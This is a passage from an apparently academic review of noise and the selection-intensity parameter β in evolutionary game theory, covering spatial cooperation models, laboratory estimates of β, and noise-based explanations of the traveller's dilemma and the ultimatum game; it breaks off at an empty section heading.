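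*Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) connects the update rules with one formula. Players choose between their own strategy and those of all their neighbours, and a parameter sets how strongly they prefer their own. If they never keep their own strategy, the rule is death–birth updating, and a cooperator succeeds by earning more than the players two steps away. As the preference for their own strategy grows without bound, the condition becomes that of birth–death updating. A cooperator must then earn more than its immediate neighbours, which is harder because those are the players it helps. If players neither favour nor disfavour their own strategy, they follow a rule for which Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed k + 2.

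The benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires can differ greatly on the same grid. With Wang and Perc's payoffs, random choice of neighbour and K = 0.1, a few cooperators survived when the benefit was 46 times the cost, but none did when it was 34 times the cost. Under death–birth updating with weak selection, a ratio above 4 is enough to give cooperators a better-than-neutral chance of taking over. The comparison is rough because this is a different test from long-term survival.

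When players have different numbers of neighbours, the average number approximates k well in the death–birth rule. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that this holds if everyone revises their strategy equally often, and that a lower benefit-to-cost ratio is enough for cooperation if players with more neighbours revise less often.

Most of these formulas come from pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy but ignores larger patterns. It matches simulations well under weak selection. On the square grid at low noise, it wrongly predicts that the threshold rises to 2, rather than falling to 1, as K goes to zero. Szabó and colleagues needed to track blocks of at least four players to get the right limit.

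### Opposite effects at strong selection

Roca and colleagues compare the two limits across other games. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, and write S for the payoff of a lone cooperator and T for that of a lone defector. Under weak selection, Ohtsuki and Nowak's result means that a random network with k neighbours has the same effect as adding Δ to S and subtracting it from T in a well-mixed population. For Fermi imitation,

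Δ = (S − T + 1)/(k − 2)

The stag hunt from the two-player case has S = −0.8 and T = 0.9. With four neighbours, Δ is −0.35, which changes the payoffs to S = −1.15 and T = 1.25. These are prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so stag hunting dies out from any starting point. In a well-mixed population, it could take over if it started out common enough.

Since Δ depends only on S − T, a snowdrift game with S = 0.1 and T = 1.8 also has a Δ of −0.35. Under weak selection, the network should therefore hurt cooperation equally in both games. Under strong selection, the network generally affects stag hunts and snowdrift games differently, often in opposite directions. Roca and colleagues find that when players copy only higher earners, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, lattices with many triangles promote cooperation in stag hunts and reduce it somewhat in snowdrift games. When players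 choose best responses instead of imitating, the network has almost no effect, except that a regular lattice changes how many initial cooperators a stag hunt needs.

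## Measuring β in people: laboratory games with repeated revision

In the lattice models, cooperation depends on the noise level, on whom players compare themselves with, and on whether they imitate at all. A modeller can choose these freely, but *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) tried to measure them in people.

### Sixteen students on a grid

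The experiment involved 400 first-semester biology students from Kiel, Cologne and Bonn, in 25 groups of 16. Each student had a place on a 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges joined up, and so had four neighbours. In every round, a student either cooperated with all four or defected against all four, and received the sum of these payoffs in euros:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
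| Cooperate | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Defect | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Defecting always paid 0.10 euros more per pairing than cooperating, or 0.40 euros more per round. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. They played 25 rounds and kept their winnings, which would be 10 euros each if everyone always defected and 30 euros each if everyone always cooperated. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while in the other ten the computer reshuffled the students every round, which would break up any cluster of cooperators.

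Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with reshuffled ones, then declined in both treatments. The treatments did not differ significantly, and Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters of cooperators even with fixed neighbours.

The students switched strategies too often for clusters to last. With fixed neighbours, a cooperator surrounded by four cooperators defected in the next round with probability 0.28 ± 0.07 (45 decisions), and a defector surrounded by four defectors cooperated with probability 0.25 ± 0.01 (1,400 decisions). Imitation cannot explain these switches because no neighbour was playing the other strategy, so Traulsen and colleagues count them as mutations. At a rate of 0.25, a uniform group of 16 would produce an average of four mutants per round, far too many for the rare-mutation method.

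These switches were not necessarily random, since a cooperator among cooperators earns 0.40 more by defecting, and a defector among defectors may hope to restart cooperation. They also became less common with time. At first, 38% of all decisions differed from what the best-paid player in the neighbourhood had done. This share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end.

A player who chooses at random between two strategies will make the choice that imitation predicts half the time by chance. Traulsen and colleagues therefore simulated players who at first chose at random with probability 0.76 and otherwise copied the best earner. They chose at random less often later. Cooperation among the simulated players declined much as it did among the students, and keeping their neighbours fixed made little difference.

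### The fitted β

To estimate β, Traulsen and colleagues used every decision in the fixed groups where a student had at least one neighbour with the other strategy, which gave 1,524 decisions by cooperators and 2,791 by defectors. They compared the student's payoff with that of the best-paid neighbour who had played the other strategy, and fitted the Fermi curve to the probability of switching. This gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25. Using the average payoff of all neighbours with the other strategy instead gave β = 1.15 ± 0.23.

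They also fitted cooperators and defectors separately, with the version of the Fermi curve that allows for a reluctance to switch, 1/[1 + exp(α − βΔ)]. For cooperators, β was 0.67 ± 0.28 and α was −0.11 ± 0.23. For defectors, β was 0.99 ± 0.23 and α was 0.79 ± 0.14. These fits give the following probabilities of switching:

| Neighbour's payoff minus own, in euros | Joint fit | Cooperators | Defectors |
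|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The joint β is higher than both separate ones. Cooperators mostly faced defectors who earned more, and defectors mostly faced cooperators who earned less, so the right-hand side of the joint curve consists mainly of cooperators and the left-hand side mainly of defectors. Cooperators were also more likely to switch at any given payoff difference, which makes the joint curve steeper. Part of the joint β of 1.20 therefore reflects a difference between cooperators and defectors, not a response to payoffs.

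The paper's summary equations add the spontaneous switching rates of 0.28 and 0.25 to the separate curves, but those curves already describe all switches, so the equations seem to count spontaneous switching twice. The error margins are also calculated as if every decision were independent, although each student made 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The fitted rule also differs from the one in most lattice models, where a player looks at one random neighbour. Under that rule, a cooperator with one defector among four neighbours would consider the defector only a quarter of the time, whereas the fit assumes that the student always does. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, explain that the random-neighbour rule would be hard to test because the data do not show which neighbour a student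 was considering.

Assuming a different revision rule gives a different β for the same students. Under the logit rule, a student's choice depends only on the 0.40 euros gained by defecting. Students with fixed neighbours cooperated in about 27% of the first 24 rounds, and the logit rule would need a β of about 2.5 per euro to match that rate. But logit players would cooperate equally often whatever they and their neighbours had just done. In the experiment, cooperators with cooperating neighbours cooperated again 72% of the time, compared with 25% for defectors with defecting neighbours.

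### Euros, cents and β = 1

Traulsen and colleagues state the payoffs in euros, but the students' displays showed them in units of ten cents, so 6 meant 0.60 euros. It matters which unit the fitted β refers to. If β were 1.20 per ten cents, a cooperator would switch with probability 0.998 when the best-paid defecting neighbour earned 50 cents more, and a defector would almost never copy a cooperator who earned 50 cents less.

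The number of switches rules this out. There would have been well over 1,000 switches to defection but only about 350 to cooperation, nearly all of them by defectors with no cooperating neighbour. Yet the first total can exceed the second by at most 168, the number of students in the fixed groups who started out cooperating. The fitted β must therefore be 1.20 per euro, and it has these equivalents:

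| Payoff unit | β | Noise level K |
|---|---|---|
| One euro | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| Ten cents | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| One cent | 0.012 | 83 |
| Payoff for mutual cooperation in one pairing (0.30 euros) | 0.36 | 2.8 |

All four rows describe the same behaviour. The last row is closest to the convention in lattice models, where K = 0.32 was best for cooperators on a square grid. The students were far noisier, although the payoff table and copying rule also differed.

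Modellers sometimes cite experiments when they set β to 1. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), for example, describes this choice as consistent with "human behavioural experiments". In one version of the paper's game, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. These payoffs have no currency, so we can't apply a β measured with payoffs in euros until we decide how many euros one unit is worth.

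The students' β of 1.20 per euro can reasonably be converted to the model's units in more than one way. Cooperating costs 1 in the model and cost the students 0.10 euros, which gives a β of 0.12. The gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is also 1 in the model but was 0.20 euros for the students, which gives 0.24. Depending on the conversion, β = 1 means about four or eight times as much sensitivity to payoffs as the students showed.

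Cimpeanu and colleagues also use β = 1 for both a well-mixed population, where players average their payoffs, and a square grid, where they add payoffs from four neighbours. The same average advantage per partner therefore counts four times as much on the grid. None of this makes β = 1 a bad choice for exploring a model, but the 2010 experiment can't justify it.

### Do people copy those who earn more?

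Grujić and colleagues, who include three of the original experimenters, reanalysed the data from all 400 students. They found no significant difference between fixed and reshuffled neighbours in how often students cooperated, how much they earned, how strongly they responded to payoff differences or how often they switched spontaneously. The median student won 15.4 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.0 with reshuffled ones.

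Grujić and colleagues also tested whether students imitated their best-paid neighbour at all. About three quarters of decisions matched what that neighbour had done. But the best-paid neighbour was almost always a defector, so a student who defected for any reason usually appeared to be imitating. To measure how much of the match was coincidence, the researchers kept each student's decisions and assigned neighbours at random, 10,000 times. Decisions matched the best-paid neighbour only slightly more often with the real neighbours than with the random ones, though the difference was statistically significant.

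The competing account is "moody conditional cooperation", in which a person responds to their own last move and to how many neighbours cooperated. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, but those who had just defected were less likely to switch to cooperation. When Grujić and colleagues pooled the two groups, they found no significant effect of the number of cooperating neighbours.

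A moody player's choices can fit a Fermi curve well even if the player never looks at anyone else's payoff. In this game, each additional cooperating neighbour raises a player's payoff by 0.30 euros, whether the player cooperates or defects. If the best-paid neighbour's payoff stays the same, that neighbour's lead shrinks by 0.30 euros. Both kinds of moody player are also less likely to switch when more neighbours cooperate, so they switch less when the lead is smaller, as payoff imitators would.

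Suppose a cooperator cooperates again with probability 0.3 if no neighbour cooperated, plus 0.1 for each neighbour who did. The probability of switching then rises by 0.1 for every 0.30 euros of the neighbour's lead. A Fermi curve with a β of 1.3 has this slope at its midpoint, so an experimenter could report a β close to the measured one even for a player who responds only to actions.

An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by giving some players random bonuses, which would change who earns more without changing how many neighbours cooperated. The 2010 experiment had no such variation because the students' actions determined every payoff.

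The effect of the network may not depend on which account is right. Grujić and colleagues simulated three rules, each fitted to the students: imitation of the best earner with random choices, the Fermi rule with mutation, and moody conditional cooperation. Fixed neighbours increased cooperation only under imitation without random choices, and not under any of the three fitted rules, even on much larger grids. The researchers caution that other payoffs could give a different result.

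### Do costly mistakes become rarer?

Logit noise and uniform mistakes can select different conventions, so it matters whether people make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lower their payoff more. Several experiments have tested this by letting people revise their strategies many times and recording when they failed to play a best response to the previous round.

*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found that people on a network chose best responses 96% of the time. They deviated less often when deviating meant a larger loss, as the logit rule predicts, but some people deviated much more often than others.

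Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, estimated β in a laboratory game with repeated revision. Groups of 20 sat in a virtual circle, and each person's neighbours were the two nearest players on either side. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue. They earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own favourite colour. Favourite colours alternated around the circle. This experiment and a second one on a slightly different network involved 260 people in total. The fitted logit rule had β = 1.5 per unit, with a standard error of 0.02.

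With a bonus of 1, a group in which everyone chooses their favourite colour would never change without noise, since each person earns 3 and would earn 2 by switching. At β = 1.5, however, a player switches with probability 0.18, and two switches near each other can set off a chain of best responses that turns the whole circle one colour. Switching away from that colour lowers a player's payoff by at least 3, so each player does so with probability at most 0.011. With a bonus of 3, switching away from a favourite colour in the mixed state also lowers the payoff by 3, so that state should last.

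The groups behaved as the logit rule predicts. All three groups with the low bonus soon settled on one colour, while members of all three groups with the high bonus kept to their favourite colours. Mäs and Helbing estimated β from the same experiments, so this was not a fully independent test, but their simulations gave similar predictions for other values of β.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found less support for logit. They had 240 people play in groups of 20 for 200 rounds. Everyone chose between two actions and earned the average payoff against all the others in their group. Part of each group preferred one action and the rest preferred the other. In one version, 11 players got 57 for matching on the first action and 43 for matching on the second, while the other nine got 33 and 67.

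In Lim and Neary's experiment, more than 92% of choices were best responses, yet every group left at least one equilibrium after reaching it. Mistakes were rarer when the best response had a higher payoff, but they found no consistent effect of the mistaken choice's payoff. Under the logit rule, the probability of a mistake depends on the difference between the two payoffs.

Their design makes these two effects hard to separate. If ten of the 19 others choose the first action, one of the 11 players who prefer it gets 30 from choosing it and 20 from the alternative. If 18 do, the figures are 54 and 2. As long as the first action remains the best response, its payoff determines the other one, so a regression can separate the effects only by comparing periods when different actions were best. This may be why *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, a 2018 paper whose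 authors include Hwang, Lim and Neary, describes the earlier result as evidence that mistakes do depend on payoffs.

The timing of mistakes is stronger evidence against logit. A player who had just deviated from the best response deviated again about half the time, compared with 3 to 4% for a player who had not. Under the logit rule, a mistake in one round does not make another more likely if the payoffs stay the same. Players also deviated mainly towards the action their own side preferred. In exit surveys, some said they had done so to show they were unhappy with the current outcome. Mäs and Nax, by contrast, found little clustering of deviations in time. Their subjects did not know the other players' payoffs, so they had less reason to expect that holding out would persuade anyone.

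Hwang and colleagues gave players five strategies, which allowed more possible mistakes. In each of five sessions, two populations of ten people played 200 rounds, and partners earned something only if they chose the same strategy. Each player knew only their own payoffs. Of the 1,012 choices that were not best responses, 844 were for a strategy that would have paid the player at least as much as the best response if the partner had matched it. Hwang and colleagues call these choices intentional. In one common situation, half of random mistakes would have counted as intentional, but the actual share was 94% in one population and 41% in the other.

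People also deviated from the best response less often when doing so cost them more. The estimated effect was statistically significant in all five sessions and corresponds to a β between 0.003 and 0.006 per token, where a token was worth one Hong Kong dollar. But a logit rule with such a β would produce far more mistakes than people made. The average player earned about 100 tokens in a paid round. If the best option pays 100 tokens more than each of the other four, a logit player with β = 0.004 picks it only 27% of the time. The players picked the best response 93% of the time, which would take a β of about 0.04. Mistakes therefore became rarer with cost only about a tenth as steeply as a logit rule with the right overall error rate would predict.

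This affects which convention should last. Hwang and colleagues prove that intentional mistakes select the most equal division of payoffs under logit. If all intentional mistakes are equally likely, they instead select the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' payoffs. Three of their five sessions converged to the Nash convention and one to the equal division, but they point out that 200 rounds are too few to show which would last in the long run. Jonathan Newton, a coauthor, notes elsewhere that experiments on other games have found a mixture of best response and imitation, so even the rule from which people deviate may vary.

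### Comparing estimates

To compare these values of β, we can multiply each by a typical payoff per round:

| Experiment | What β describes | β | Typical payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | Copying a neighbour | 1.20 per euro | 0.62 euros | 0.7 |
| Mäs and Helbing | Choosing between two colours | 1.5 per unit | 4.5 units | 7 |
| Hwang and colleagues | How fast mistakes decline with cost | 0.003 to 0.006 per token | 102 tokens | 0.3 to 0.6 |

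The products don't rank the three groups by rationality, because each β belongs to a different rule and task. Players in the colour game could easily work out a best response, while the students on the grid faced a conflict between their own interest and the group's.

Converting everything to money would not solve the problem either. Mäs and Helbing paid two Swiss francs per unit, but only for three randomly chosen rounds out of 150. Their β is 0.75 per franc if we count what a unit is worth in a paid round, and 37.5 per franc if we count what it adds to expected earnings.

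A person's β may also depend on the other payoffs they have recently seen. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) drew the payoffs of coordination games from either a narrow or a wide range, and found that people coordinated more often when the range was narrow. They had predicted this by assuming that people use their limited attention efficiently, and so judge payoffs more precisely when the payoffs vary less. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to noise in how people perceive payoffs. If they are right, a β measured with one set of payoffs may not apply to the same people with another set, even if both sets are in the same currency.

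## The traveller's dilemma and the ultimatum game: noise as an explanation of what people do

In most of the laboratory games so far, noise made people miss a best response now and then. Noise can have much larger effects when one player's mistakes change what is best for the others. The traveller's dilemma and the ultimatum game have become test cases for whether this explains why people don't play as game theory predicts. In the traveller's dilemma, people ask for far more than the equilibrium amount, and in the ultimatum game, they turn down money even though refusing it leaves them with nothing.

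### The lowest claim

Kaushik Basu introduced the traveller's dilemma in 1994. In *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, Holt (2005) tells it as a story about an airline that loses two travellers' identical suitcases. The travellers go into separate rooms, and each claims an amount between 80 and 200. Both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the airline also pays a reward R to the traveller who claimed less and deducts R from the other's payment. With R = 5, travellers who claim 200 and 150 receive 145 and 155 respectively.

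If both travellers plan to claim 200, either can do better by claiming 199, which pays 199 + 5 = 204. The same reasoning applies to every shared claim above 80. Unequal claims can't be an equilibrium either, because the higher claimant would gain R by matching the lower claim. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to claim 80, and this holds for any R larger than the smallest amount by which a traveller can undercut.

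### What people claim

In *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999), Capra, Goeree and colleagues tested whether R affects what people claim. Groups of about 10 to 12 played ten rounds, with a new random partner in each, and claimed between 80 and 200 cents. Holt, one of the experimenters, describes the results for six values of R. The last column gives the average claim in a logit equilibrium, which is explained below.

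| R, in cents | Average claim in the experiment | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 180 at first, then slightly higher | 183 |
| 10 | About 180 at first, then slightly higher | 174 |
| 20 | Between 100 and 150 | 149 |
| 25 | Between 100 and 150 | 133 |
| 50 | Above 120 at first, then close to 80 | 95 |
| 80 | About 120 at first, then close to 80 | 88 |

So Nash equilibrium predicts behavior well when R is large and badly when it is small. With a small R, experience moved people away from the equilibrium. In a classroom version with R = 10, one team started at the equilibrium claim of 80, saw that its opponents had claimed 195, and raised its own claims. It earned 409 cents over four rounds, compared with the 360 it would have earned if it had kept claiming 80.

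People also respond to R when they play only once. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites an experiment with claims between 180 and 300. About 80% of the subjects claimed at least 290 when R was small, and about 80% claimed 180 when R was large. Training in game theory doesn't seem to lead people to the equilibrium. In another experiment the paper cites, 38 of 45 game theorists claimed between 90 and the maximum of 100.

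### How noise raises claims

Suppose a traveller with R = 10 considers raising a claim by one cent. The traveller loses 10 cents if the other has claimed exactly the old amount, loses 9 cents if the other has claimed exactly the new amount, and gains one cent if the other has claimed more. Raising the claim therefore pays if the other is at least 19 times as likely to have claimed more than the new amount as to have claimed each of those two amounts, taken separately.

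If R = 10 and the other traveller picks any amount from 80 to 200 cents at random, raising a claim by one cent is worthwhile up to a claim of about 180. With R = 50, the two possible losses from a raise add up to 99 cents, and the best claim is only about 100. With R = 80, they add up to 159 cents, and no raise is worthwhile because it gains one cent against each higher claim and there are only 121 possible claims. The best reply to a completely random opponent therefore already depends on R in roughly the way people's claims do.

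A logit equilibrium, in which choice probabilities reproduce themselves under the logit rule, carries this reasoning through to the end. Holt does this on a spreadsheet with R = 10, K = 10 cents and claims in steps of ten:

1. Suppose everyone expects the other to claim 80. Claiming 80 then pays 80, and every higher claim pays 70. A difference of 10 makes the claim of 80 only 2.7 times as likely as each of the 12 others, so the average claim is 133.
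2. Now everyone expects this spread of claims. The best replies are 180 and 190, which pay about 124, while 80 pays only 88. The average claim rises to 166.
3. Two more rounds of the same calculation bring the average to 178, where it stays.

Capra and colleagues estimated K at 8.3 cents, with a standard error of 0.5, which makes β 12 per dollar. The last column of the table comes from solving the equilibrium condition at this β, with claims treated as continuous. A single β reproduces the large effect of R, although the claims in the experiment were closer to the ends of the range than the equilibrium predicts.

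The high claims are not just random errors added to a Nash equilibrium. For R = 10, the same calculation gives these averages at other values of β:

| β, per cent | Average claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 140 |
| 0.12 | 174 |
| 1 | 156 |
| 20 | 100 |
| Unbounded | 80 |

At moderate β, people claim more than the 140 they would average by choosing at random. Even at β = 1, where a player picks the better of two options more than 99% of the time if they differ by five cents, the average claim is almost twice the equilibrium. Undercutting any particular amount rarely earns the reward as long as claims are spread out.

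A logit equilibrium also assumes that everyone has the same β and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. There is some evidence against this. In a traveller's dilemma experiment in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics (2022)*, subjects played many versions of the game without learning the results, and they differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied R separately for each player and found that raising only a player's own R lowered that player's claims as much as raising both. People therefore respond strongly to their own incentives but may not fully anticipate how others respond to theirs.

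### High claims through evolution

Manapat, Rand and colleagues (2012), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics resolve the Traveler's Dilemma*, obtained similar results without assuming that players work out a reply. They varied selection intensity and the mutation rate in a finite population. Comparing two strategies shows how high claims can succeed in such a population.

Take a large population in which some players claim x and the rest claim a lower amount, y. Two high claimants earn x each, two low claimants earn y each, and in a mixed pair the low claimant gets 2R more than the high claimant. By the usual test for risk dominance, the high claim is more likely to replace the low one than the reverse if

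x − y > 2R

So a claim of 199 tends to replace a claim of 200, but with R = 10 a claim of 150 tends to replace a claim of 100. With R = 80, no claim can replace a lower one in this way, because the gap needed is larger than the whole range of 120.

When selection is weak and mutations are rare, the ranking rule of Antal and colleagues adds up these pairwise advantages. Under this rule, the highest claim is the most common if R is below 30 cents, and the lowest is the most common if R is above 30. When mutations are frequent, the most common claim is the best reply to a random opponent, which is about 200 − 2R or 80, whichever is higher. Both results roughly fit the experiment, but they concern only which claim is most common. Under very weak selection, all claims are almost equally common and the average stays near 140, so matching the observed averages requires stronger selection.

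*An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas (Iyer, Reyes and Killingback, 2014)* explains high claims by smoothing the game's payoffs, whereas β smooths the players' choices. The replicator equation does not explain people's claims in the original game, but in the smoothed version evolution leads to claims like those in experiments.

The argument from pairwise comparisons also depends on how far a mutant's claim can be from the others. A claim of 150 can replace a claim of 100 only if some mutant makes it. If mutants differ from the rest by only a few cents, successful mutants are more likely to undercut the others, and claims move down to 80. The same assumption about mutations was disputed in work on the ultimatum game.

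### Noise and fair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. In experiments, responders often reject low offers, and many proposers offer more than the minimum.

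Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, asked whether noisy evolution could produce this behaviour. They simulated 100 players, each with an offer p and a demand q, the smallest offer the player would accept. Everyone played everyone else in both roles. At each step, one random player adopted the strategy of another, chosen with probability proportional to exp(β × average payoff). With probability u, the player instead drew a new offer and demand at random, each anywhere from nothing to the whole sum.

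Under very weak selection, average offers and demands were both close to 50%. As β rose, both fell towards zero, but demands fell faster. At intermediate values, the averages matched the ranges that Rand and colleagues took from experiments, which were 30 to 50% for offers and 20 to 35% for demands. Their abstract gives 25 to 40% for demands. At higher mutation rates, β had to be higher to match the data.

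Their analysis of weak selection explains how demanding more can help. Suppose mutations are rare and a fair player, who offers and demands 30%, meets an unfair player, who offers and demands 10%. When the fair player proposes, the unfair player accepts, and they get 70% and 30%. When the unfair player proposes, the fair player refuses and both get nothing. By refusing, the fair player gives up 10% but makes the unfair player lose 90%, so the fair player comes out 40 points ahead.

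A higher demand beats more of the possible strategies, but by a smaller margin, and the best compromise is to offer and demand one third. When mutations are frequent, players meet all kinds of opponents and their own total matters more than their lead over one rival. The best strategy is then to accept everything and offer half. Between these extremes, the most common strategy depends on the population size N times u. If Nu is above 1, it is

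p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu), q = 1/(2 + Nu)

With 100 players and a mutation rate of 3%, this gives an offer of 40% and a demand of 20%.

Rand and colleagues also tested two predictions on 140 people recruited online, who played once for 40 cents. People who learned their habits where it was hard to tell who was successful, which corresponds to weak selection, should offer and demand more. People who learned them among others who behaved inconsistently, which corresponds to frequent mutation, should offer more but not demand more. The researchers asked participants how clear it was who was successful in daily life and how accurate first impressions were. The answers were related to offers and demands as predicted (p-values between 0.016 and 0.031 for the three expected effects, and 0.57 for the one expected to be absent). The support is weak because single survey questions stood in for β and the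 mutation rate, and people who answered differently may also differ in other ways that affect their offers.

### Biased mutations

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue that random mutation, more than selection, produced these fair averages. A new random demand is 50% on average. If the players demand 10%, most mutants demand more, so mutation raises demands while selection lowers them. Lowering β weakens selection but leaves mutation unchanged.

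They repeated the simulations with local mutations, which change an offer or demand by at most ten percentage points up or down. This lowered average offers and demands at the same β, and selection had to be much weaker to match the experiments. Some upward pressure remained, because a proposer who offers too little loses more than a responder who demands too much, but it was much smaller than the effect of the biased mutations.

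Akdeniz and van Veelen also question how much evidence a match between averages provides. Without selection, the average is 50% because that is the middle of the range. Under very strong selection, it is close to zero. For any average between 0 and 50%, there is therefore some β that produces it. If the model had allowed only offers and demands of up to half the sum, the average without selection would have been 25%.

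Averages over a long simulation can also hide what players do at any one time. In an example with β = 0.001 and u = 0.001, nearly everyone had the same strategy at any given moment, but that strategy changed over time, covering the whole range. Average offers were below average demands almost as often as above them. Experiments find much more variation within populations and much less between them. This β is far below the values of 0.03 to 100 for which Rand and colleagues plotted full distributions, so the example does not directly describe their best fits. It is more relevant to the version with local mutations, which needs weak selection to match the averages.

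### How many people demand nothing?

The two papers seem to disagree about what responders will demand. Rand and colleagues find that the most common strategy has a demand above zero. Akdeniz and van Veelen state that zero should be the most common demand, because accepting an offer always pays the responder more than rejecting it.

Under weak selection with rare mutations, both can be right. The ranking rule for that case gives each strategy a score of

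p − 2p² + q − q², plus 1 if p is at least q

The score is highest when p and q are both one third, as Rand and colleagues found, so this is the most common combination of offer and demand. The most common demand on its own is zero, however, because the score averaged over all offers falls by q² as the demand rises from zero to q. A player who demands nothing would accept any offer they might make themselves. If everyone demands one third, a third of the possible offers would be rejected, leaving the whole population with nothing.

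Testing the second prediction requires only data on the smallest offers responders would accept. If noise were the only reason for rejections, higher minimums should be steadily rarer, starting from zero. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies in which responders stated their minimums in advance, and more people had a minimum between 25 and 50% of the total than below 25%.

They also compared people with selfish logit players. A selfish logit responder who sees an offer x before deciding accepts it with probability 1/[1 + exp(−βx)]. This responder should accept an offer of zero half the time and any positive offer more often. In 11 pooled studies, people accepted offers of zero significantly less than half the time and rejected some low positive offers more often than they accepted them. No β can reproduce this if responders care only about money. A logit rule could still fit if its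 payoffs included a dislike of unfair offers.

Akdeniz and van Veelen favour commitment as the alternative explanation. Rejecting an offer costs a responder money, but if proposers sometimes know what the responder will accept, a reputation for refusing low offers brings better offers and can be worth that cost. In their simulations, average demands rose as proposers learned more often what responders would accept, even with local mutations.

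### What noise can rule out

A model with a free noise parameter may fit data simply because it is flexible. In 2008, Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok raised a stronger objection to quantal response equilibrium, the general theory that includes logit equilibrium. The theory adds random disturbances to payoffs. They proved that, even under strong restrictions on these disturbances, the theory "can rationalize any distribution of behavior in any normal form game".

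By choosing the probabilities of the random disturbances added to payoffs, a modeller can produce any choice frequency. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) illustrate this in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* with two options that pay 1 and 2. The better option has no disturbance. The worse one gets a bonus of 2 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 18 otherwise, so its disturbance averages zero. A player who maximises payoff plus disturbance then picks the worse option 90% of the time.

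They reply that the proof allows disturbances to depend on each other or to have a different distribution for each option. Applied work almost always assumes independent disturbances with the same distribution for every option. Under that assumption, the better of two options is chosen more than half the time, whether the noise is logit, probit or something else. This can still allow a wide range of behaviour, such as any cooperation rate below 50% in a prisoner's dilemma.

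The restriction is stronger when one β has to fit several treatments. In the traveller's dilemma, the same β had to fit high claims at R = 5 and low claims at R = 80. For selfish responders in the ultimatum game, the restriction alone was enough to reject the model.

### One β for several games

The evidence would be even stronger if a β from one game predicted behaviour in another. Goeree and colleagues give an encouraging example from two experiments by Russell Cooper and coauthors, one on a prisoner's dilemma and the other on a battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players earn something only if they choose different options, and both prefer the same option. At β = 0.4, the logit equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma has 22% cooperation, and people cooperated 20 to 25% of the time. The same β gives a probability of 0.39 for the less attractive option in the battle of the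 sexes. The observed frequency was 0.37, while the symmetric Nash equilibrium gives 0.25.

Goeree and colleagues nevertheless warn that there is generally no reason to expect a β from one experiment to work in another that has different subjects and pays them differently. Two games that share a β are also weak evidence, because two is a small sample and the logit predictions for the second game can only fall between 0.25 and 0.5.

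Changing the size of the payoffs is a more direct test. If β is fixed, multiplying all payoffs by four in the battle of the sexes above would lower the logit probability of the less attractive option from 0.39 to 0.31, while the Nash equilibrium would stay at 0.25. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber ran such a test in 2000, using two-player games with a single, mixed equilibrium. The logit equilibrium described people's choices better than the Nash equilibrium did, but larger payoffs did not clearly have the predicted effect. If behaviour stays the same when payoffs are four times as large, the fitted β must fall to a quarter of its earlier value.

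Stakes matter in some games. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing prize. The equilibrium is to take at once, but fewer than 10% of people do so in ordinary experiments. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment with potential payoffs of thousands of dollars, in which players ended the game earlier, though most still didn't take at the first opportunity. A fixed β predicts a change in this direction.

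Risk aversion could explain part of the weaker response in other games. A risk-averse player values each extra dollar less than the one before, so quadrupling the money less than quadruples its value to that player. Holt reports that logit predictions for matching pennies games overstated how strongly people respond to a large payoff of their own, and that allowing for risk aversion corrected this. In such cases β may be stable once we measure payoffs by their value to the player.

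Two theories from 2025 instead let β change with the game. Frydman and Nunnari make β depend on how much payoffs vary, while Compte's theory halves β when all payoffs double. Compte's theory would explain why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber saw so little effect of payoff size. But it would also predict that multiplying all payoffs in the centipede game by the same factor has no effect on play.

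## When the noise level itself evolves

In Compte's theory, β settles while players are still learning a game. It could also change more slowly, if players inherited it or copied it from one another, so that values of β with higher payoffs became more common. In many games β would then rise for ever, because a higher β makes a player choose the option with the higher payoff more often. In others, a lower β brings a higher payoff, even though nothing is deducted from payoffs for precision.

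### Two players with different β

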